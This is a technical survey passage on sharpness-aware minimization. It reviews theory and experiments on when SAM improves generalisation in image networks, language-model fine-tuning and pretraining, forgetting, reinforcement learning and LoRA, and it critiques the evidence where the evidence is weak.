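Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, prove that SAM can rescue a network that SGD would leave badly overfitted. (The lead author is not the Chen of the vision transformer experiments.) Their data are a simplified version of images, in which only a small part of each picture is relevant to its label:

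- Each example has a true label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability p, the label in the training set is the opposite one.
- The input consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers.
- One patch, in a random position, holds the signal, which is a fixed vector μ multiplied by the true label.
- All the other patches hold the same random noise vector, whose entries have standard deviation σ. Each example has its own noise vector.

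A network can fit such a training set by learning μ, which also works on new examples, or by memorising each example's noise vector, which doesn't. The proof uses a two-layer convolutional network. The first layer applies m filters per class to every patch and passes the results through a ReLU, and the second layer is fixed and averages the filters' outputs.

The main condition is that d must be at least of order n² for n training examples, so that the noise vectors hardly overlap and the network can tell the examples apart by their noise. The signal must also be at least about as strong as Pσ, the share p of wrong labels must be below a small constant, and the starting weights and learning rate must be small. All these bounds hold up to constants and logarithmic factors.

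Under these conditions, SGD drives the training loss towards zero however strong the signal is. If n‖μ‖⁴ is well above dP⁴σ⁴, the test error also gets close to its lowest possible value, p, the share of flipped labels. If n‖μ‖⁴ is well below dP⁴σ⁴, the test error stays at least 10 percentage points above p. The signal strength SGD needs grows as the fourth root of d, so patches 16 times as large require a signal twice as strong.

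SAM needs only the basic signal strength of about Pσ, however large d is. In the theorem, a network trained first with SAM and then with SGD also reaches a test error close to p.

The proof depends on how SAM's uphill step affects the ReLU neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to the noise in one of the batch's examples in a way that helps the network fit that example. With SGD, the next update strengthens that response, and the network begins to memorise the example. SAM first moves the weights to where the loss is higher, which weakens the response. The noise vector is long, because its squared length grows with d, so for a suitable ρ a small move is enough to switch the neuron off. A ReLU that is off has zero gradient, so the update computed at the shifted weights doesn't strengthen the response to the noise. The response to the signal still grows, and the network has learned the signal well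 by the time SGD takes over.

A network trained with SAM still eventually fits the whole training set, including the wrong labels. This does little harm because the network learned the signal first. This kind of explanation doesn't use the Hessian, since the loss of a ReLU network has kinks where the Hessian doesn't exist.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 20 training examples, all correctly labelled, and patches of 1,000 to 20,000 numbers. SAM reached low test error over a much wider range of signal strengths than plain gradient descent. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 or 1 helped gradient descent, but not enough to match SAM.

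Chen and colleagues' test on real images is less convincing. They added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and trained a WideResNet-16-8. SAM's gain rose from 0.50 points without added noise to 0.97 with moderate noise and 0.87 with heavy noise. But SGD made many more errors with the added noise, so the share of errors that SAM removed fell from 15% to 4%. If SAM helped on real images mainly by suppressing this sort of noise, we would expect that share to rise. The theory also leaves out momentum and weight decay, which they list as future work, so it can't explain why the gain in a ResNet-18 depends on weight decay.

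### SAM in the last few epochs

On ordinary image datasets, SAM seems to matter most at the end of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already seen signs of this on CIFAR-100. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied it in detail by switching from SGD to SAM at different epochs. All runs shared the same starting weights, batch order and settings, so any two were identical until one of them switched.

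For a WideResNet-16-8 on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs of a 200-epoch run gave about the same test error as using it for all 200. The top Hessian eigenvalue also fell to about the level reached with full SAM training. The accuracy result also held for several other convolutional networks and for small vision transformers that started with Adam. Five epochs of SAM add only about 2.5% to the computation of a 200-epoch run.

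Networks trained in the reverse order, with SAM for the first 80% of epochs and SGD for the rest, were still clearly worse than networks trained with SAM throughout. In a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, sharpness stayed low during SAM and jumped after a switch to plain gradient descent. It then hovered around 200, the 2/η limit for the learning rate of 0.01, however late the switch came.

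The explanation that Zhou and colleagues give is a version of the stability limits on curvature. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, B the batch size, and γ a measure of how strongly the randomness of the batches lines up with the sharply curved directions. SGD can stay at a minimum only if

S ≤ B/(γη²)

For unnormalised SAM, the condition is

S(1 + ρ²γS/B) ≤ B/(γη²)

If ρ equals η, SAM's upper limit on S is 38% lower than SGD's. In practice SGD tends to settle close to its limit, so the minimum it reaches is too sharp for SAM when training switches over. The theory predicts that the weights then leave the minimum exponentially fast. They don't go far, because the loss surface is less curved higher up the sides of the valley, and they soon settle at a flatter point in the same valley.

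Measurements on the WideResNet-16-8 support this. The training loss jumped in the first steps after the switch from SGD to SAM, and the loss had no barrier along the straight line between the SGD weights and the later SAM weights. The theory assumes squared loss and a constant ascent step, and covers only the end of training. Zhou and colleagues say it can't explain their results from using SAM early in training.

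### Do wrong labels explain the disagreement?

Wrong labels probably explain much of the difference between Baek and colleagues' results and Zhou and colleagues' results. When nearly all the labels are correct, fitting every training example does little harm. Test accuracy then depends on which of the many solutions with low training loss the network reaches, and a few epochs of SAM late in training can still change which one it reaches. When 30% of the labels are wrong, a network that fits every training example has memorised all the wrong labels, and test accuracy peaks much earlier in training. SAM in the last few epochs could then help only by undoing the memorisation.

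The two groups also measured accuracy at different times, Baek and colleagues at its peak and Zhou and colleagues at the end of training. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of when accuracy was measured, one would have to repeat the switching experiment with wrong labels and record both peak and final accuracy, which neither group did.

But label noise doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues' theory disagrees with Zhou and colleagues' experiments. In the theorem, training starts with SAM and then switches to SGD, the order that gave little benefit on CIFAR. The artificial-data experiment had no wrong labels, so SAM was suppressing noise in the inputs.

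The learning rate is a more likely reason. The theorem requires a very small one, which puts the 2/η limit far above the curvature of most minima, so SGD may stay close to where SAM left it. With the larger learning rates used in practice, SGD seems to lose the benefit of early SAM quickly. Real images also differ greatly from the theory's data, in which each example contains a long noise vector nearly orthogonal to all the others.

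Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, switching SAM on after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of training. With ρ = 0.02, accuracy fell steadily from 77.1% for the earliest start to 76.6% for the latest, compared with 76.4% without SAM. They conclude that SAM works better the earlier it starts, but the differences are small, and with ρ = 0.05 no starting point beat the baseline. All these runs used SAM until the end, so they don't test the theorem's order of SAM first and SGD second.

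Still, starting SAM at 90% gave less than a third of the gain from starting at 10%, whereas Zhou and colleagues got nearly the full gain from the last few epochs. The learning rate schedule may explain this too. The ImageNet runs used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate is about 2% of its peak at the 90% mark and then falls towards zero, so SAM could move the weights only a little. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out the last drops in the learning rate. Late SAM may therefore work well only if the learning rate is still high enough for the weights to leave the minimum that SGD found.

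## Why is the gain less reliable in language models?

SAM has helped when researchers fine-tuned language models on small labelled datasets, although a later attempt failed to reproduce this. In pretraining on a huge corpus, SAM usually has no effect or does slight harm. The model sees each passage about once, so it has little chance to overfit. SAM can also lower a language model's sharpness just by making its predictions more confident. Recent work suggests that pretraining with SAM can still be useful, because the model often loses less of its ability during later fine-tuning or compression.

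### Fine-tuning T5

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (Bahri, Mobahi and Tay, 2021) fine-tuned T5 language models, pretrained on web text, in four sizes from 77 million to 3 billion weights. The base optimiser was AdaFactor, a relative of Adam. The paper computed the perturbation ε from a quarter of each batch, so SAM made training about 25% slower instead of twice as slow.

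These are the overall scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, with all the training data and with 5% of it:

| Weights | All data: without SAM | With SAM | Gain | 5% of data: without SAM | With SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 67.7 | 68.4 | 0.7 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 1.7 |
| 250 million | 75.3 | 78.5 | 3.2 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 3.8 |
| 800 million | 84.3 | 84.6 | 0.3 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 1.5 |
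| 3 billion | 87.2 | 89.1 | 1.9 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 1.1 |

With all the data, SAM also raised the overall score on GLUE, an older set of tests, by 0.1 to 2.1 points across all model sizes. It helped on three question-answering datasets too. On TriviaQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 15.3% to 17.4% for the 250-million-weight model and from 31.1% to 32.6% for the largest. Gains on questions in nine languages were under a point.

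The results of Bahri and colleagues only partly support their claim that SAM helps particularly when training data are scarce. On SuperGLUE, cutting the data to 5% raised SAM's gain for the three smaller models and lowered it for the largest. On TriviaQA, the gain in exact answers was smaller with 5% of the data at every model size, and the largest model did 0.8 points worse with SAM. Part of the claim is based on proportional gains, which look larger when the baseline is low.

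In the T5 experiments, the researchers expected SAM to help small models most but found no clear pattern with size. Shin and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gain grew with model size. The T5 experiments used the same ρ of 0.15 for the three larger models, which could have hidden some growth if larger networks need a larger ρ.

Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the best checkpoint separately for each task and metric. On SuperGLUE, they picked from about 250 checkpoints using the same data they used for scoring. Some single-task results also suggest considerable noise. For example, on the full data, the smallest model lost 6 points on one SuperGLUE task with SAM and gained 7.7 on another. They chose ρ on SuperGLUE and reused it for GLUE and the three English question-answering datasets, so tuning ρ can't explain the gains on those datasets.

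*Temperon* (Mastromichalakis, 2026) failed to reproduce these gains with RoBERTa-base, another pretrained language model, on four GLUE tasks with five random seeds each. With ρ = 0.05, SAM did worse than AdamW on all four tasks, and the average score fell from 80.5 to 79.5 while computation nearly doubled. Smaller values of ρ removed the harm but never produced a gain. These experiments used a different architecture and base optimiser from the T5 experiments, and a smaller training budget, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters. Kaddour and colleagues' results fall somewhere between the two studies, with clear gains on only four of ten language tasks.

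### Two ways to lower sharpness

The failure is more consistent in pretraining. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025), Singh, Mobahi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on C4, a large collection of web text. SAM typically had a higher loss on held-out text than AdamW throughout training.

To explain this, they split SAM's gradient into a part from the prediction errors and a part from the Jacobian, much as Baek and colleagues did for wrong labels. A language model outputs one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the loss is

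∇L(w) = J(w)ᵀr(w)

Here J is the Jacobian of the scores, and r is p − y, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer y. Leaving out terms of order ρ², SAM's gradient is

∇L(w + ε) ≈ ∇L(w) + [J(w)ᵀr(w + ε) − ∇L(w)] + [J(w + ε)ᵀr(w) − ∇L(w)]

The first bracket is the logit part, where only the prediction errors feel the perturbation. The second is the functional part, where only the Jacobian does. To the same accuracy, the two brackets equal Gε and Fε, where G + F is the Hessian and, for one example,

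G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F = Σₖ rₖ∇²fₖ

with fₖ the score for token k. F depends on how the network's function bends as the weights change. G shrinks as the model becomes more confident, like the curvature of the two-class loss, and it does so even if the model is confident in the wrong token.

An example with one weight shows how the parts can pull against each other. Take a two-class network with output f = w², the correct label +1 and the loss log(1 + e^(−f)). At w = 1 with ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill step goes to w = 0.9:

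| Perturbation applies to | Gradient | Difference from the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.538 | |
| Prediction error only | −0.616 | −0.078 |
| Jacobian only | −0.484 | +0.054 |
| Both (SAM) | −0.554 | −0.016 |

Training moves against the gradient, so a more negative gradient raises w faster and makes the network more confident. The logit part of SAM's gradient has this effect, while the functional part keeps w smaller, where the output reacts less to changes in it. The two effects mostly cancel.

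Singh and colleagues measured both parts of the sharpness gradient while training networks with AdamW. In vision transformers, the logit part started near zero but soon grew to about the size of the functional part. In language models, it accounted for nearly all of the gradient after the first few steps. The two parts usually pointed in somewhat opposite directions, so following the dominant logit part could undo progress on the functional one.

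Vocabulary size doesn't seem to be the cause, because the vision tests included datasets with many thousands of classes. Another possible reason is that the next word is often unpredictable, whereas an image usually has one clear label. A good language model must therefore keep its probabilities spread out, which keeps G large. Singh and colleagues did not test this idea.

### Perturbing only the Jacobian

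Their remedy, Functional-SAM, drops the logit part. The update uses

J(w + ε)ᵀr(w)

In practice, the network runs again at the shifted weights, but backpropagation starts from the prediction errors computed at the original weights. This takes as much computation as SAM. Baek and colleagues had tried nearly the same hybrid on wrongly labelled images, where it kept nearly all of SAM's gain.

Singh and colleagues also changed the direction of the uphill step. Their preconditioned SAM computes ε using AdamW's separate scaling for each weight, which ordinary SAM leaves out. The gradient tends to align with the directions in which G is largest, so the rescaling should also weaken the logit part.

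They tuned AdamW's learning rate and weight decay across model sizes, and tuned ρ for each method and size, more coarsely for the larger models. In one set of runs, every model trained for 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. In the other, the amount of text grew with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for dividing computation between model size and data. Lower loss is better:

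| Weights | Training length | AdamW | SAM | Functional-SAM, preconditioned | Improvement over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 10,000 steps | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.53 | 0.04 |
| 42.5 million | 10,000 steps | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 | 0.04 |
| 117.9 million | 10,000 steps | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.25 | 0.03 |
| 1,208 million | 10,000 steps | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.05 | 0.03 |
| 23.9 million | 20 tokens per weight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 | 0.06 |
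| 42.5 million | 20 tokens per weight | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 | 0.04 |
| 117.9 million | 20 tokens per weight | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,208 million | 20 tokens per weight | 2.63 | Failed | 2.61 | 0.02 |

SAM failed with numerical errors at the largest size. In the shorter run, it reached 3.08 when ρ was raised gradually from zero. Preconditioning alone gave part of the improvement.

The differences are small but well above the noise, since the loss varied between seeds only in about the fourth decimal place. A loss lower by 0.02 means the model gives the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. As model size increased, the improvement stayed about the same in runs with a fixed number of steps and shrank from 0.06 to 0.02 in the other runs, although the larger models there were also trained on more text.

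In these comparisons, AdamW runs for the same number of steps but uses half the computation. The other half could be used to train on more text. With AdamW, the largest model's loss fell from 3.08 after 1.3 billion tokens to 2.63 after about 24 billion, or roughly 0.1 per doubling. Later doublings probably reduced the loss by less than that, but Functional-SAM's improvement of 0.02 or 0.03 still looks small for twice the computation while new text is available.

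Sharpness measurements support the idea that flatness can be misleading here. In models with 117.9 million weights, the top Hessian eigenvalue was 9.3 with AdamW, 8.9 with preconditioned Functional-SAM and 3.4 with SAM. SAM also gave the lowest Hessian trace, but it had the highest loss on held-out text.

SAM did best at a ρ of about 0.1, the smallest nonzero value that Singh and colleagues tried, and got worse quickly as ρ increased. A smaller value might have matched or slightly beaten AdamW, so the table may understate SAM's performance a little.

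### Pretraining for later changes

SAM also did little for the base model in other pretraining experiments. Mastromichalakis trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 400 million tokens of Wikipedia text, using Muon, a newer optimiser that has become popular for large language models. Adding SAM lowered the loss from 3.318 to 3.310 and took 73% longer than Muon alone. Using SAM for only the last 30% of steps lowered the loss to 3.305 and took 23% longer than Muon alone. These are single runs, and the gap of 0.005 between the two SAM runs is within the measured noise.

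In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens. SAM's loss was similar to AdamW's or worse. They were more interested in forgetting, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one subject to get worse at everything else.

Flatness has a more direct role here than it does in test accuracy. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, then near the end of pretraining, where the gradient is small, the loss on general text rises by about

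½ΔᵀHΔ

A flatter model's loss therefore rises less when its weights move the same distance, provided the model is flat in the directions in which fine-tuning changes them. In Watts and colleagues' experiments, the formula usually overestimated this rise, and SAM lowered the curvature in those directions.

A 60-million-weight model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on program code. For the same performance on code, its loss on general text rose by about 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM. The difference between the methods grew with the amount of pretraining text. It was also larger for the 60- and 150-million-weight models than for the 20-million-weight one.

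Watts and colleagues then tested a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which its developers had pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its training on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Since this was little more than 1% of the original text, SAM's second gradient added little to the total computation. The SAM model was slightly worse at first, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning, it had forgotten 31% less than the AdamW model on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a dataset of instructions, but it showed no improvement on music data. The SAM model also lost 40% less of its benchmark score than the AdamW model when the weights were stored in 4-bit numbers, which reduces the memory a model needs.

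Part of this benefit is available without computing a second gradient. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end of training also reduced forgetting in the 60-million-weight model, though they raised pretraining loss somewhat. This fits the 2/η limit on curvature, which falls as the learning rate η rises.

### Reinforcement learning and cheaper fine-tuning

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) added SAM to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. The standard algorithm, GRPO, tends to concentrate on solutions the model already finds often. Kim and colleagues hoped SAM would help the model keep finding rarer correct solutions, so they measured both accuracy on a single attempt and the share of problems solved in at least one of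 256 attempts.

| Model | Task | One attempt: GRPO | One attempt: with SAM | 256 attempts: GRPO | 256 attempts: with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | Mathematics | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Mathematics | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Mathematics | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | Programming | 56.7% | 54.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

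SAM did not improve single-attempt accuracy. With 256 attempts, the gains are two to four points, but for Qwen2.5-Math the 95% confidence intervals extend at least 3.0 points either way. The method also centres the gradients and varies ρ with the difficulty of the problem, so SAM may not account for all of the gain. On programming, the model solved 91.5% of problems in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. Training lowered that figure, and SAM only made the drop smaller.

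SAM increased the time per step only from 90.17 to 90.56 seconds, probably because generating the answers takes most of the time and Kim and colleagues used SAM only once every few steps. In ordinary pretraining, the second gradient is a much bigger obstacle. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, call the extra computation prohibitive for large language models. Their version of SAM for Muon builds ε from the previous step's gradient, so it needs only one new gradient per step.

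Memory is another constraint, so many people fine-tune large models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trained matrices, A and B. SAM needs little extra memory to perturb A and B, but *Bi-LoRA* (2025) shows that these perturbations reach only a small part of the full weight space. The loss became flat with respect to A and B but still rose sharply under perturbations of the full weights.

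### Does the part-of-speech tagger resemble a language model?

The tagger whose gain stopped growing without early stopping is a poor guide to large models in ordinary pretraining, because it trained many times on the same small set of labelled sentences. As *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes, most language-model pretraining assumes a single pass over a large corpus. Each batch is then new text, which is consistent with the tiny gap between training and test loss that D'Angelo and colleagues found for GPT-2. That leaves little overfitting for SAM or early stopping to prevent. The goal is instead to reduce the loss quickly per unit of computation, where SAM is weakest.

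The tagger is a better guide to fine-tuning on small labelled datasets. The T5 runs on SuperGLUE used 32 million examples in total, far more than the benchmark contains, so those models also trained on the same examples repeatedly. Reporting the best checkpoint had the same effect as early stopping. But T5 started from pretrained weights, unlike the tagger, which was trained from scratch.

Pretraining can overfit too when text is scarce. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) covers hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, trained for up to 16 passes over the same text. Larger models overfitted faster, and a weight decay of 1.0 cut the overfitting by about 70%. The tagger's weight decay of 0.1 may therefore have been far too weak for so many passes over so little data. These conditions are much closer to those in which Shin and colleagues saw the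 gain stop growing.

Singh and colleagues expected their methods to help more when a model sees some text several times. But in the only direct test of SAM on repeated text covered here, Mastromichalakis trained GPT-2 for 20 passes over 20 million tokens, and the loss was higher with SAM (5.196) than without it (5.014). This was a single run with ordinary SAM, so it is weak evidence about Functional-SAM. The result still contrasts with the tagger, where SAM's lead reached nearly four points without early stopping.

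The choice of measure may explain some of this contrast. Shin and colleagues scored the tagger on accuracy, which doesn't change if the network gives the same answers with too much confidence. The language-model experiments used the loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If SAM's logit part makes a model overconfident, it could raise the loss without changing accuracy. Testing this would require recording both measures for models of several sizes on repeated text, with weight decay at 0.1 and at 1.0.
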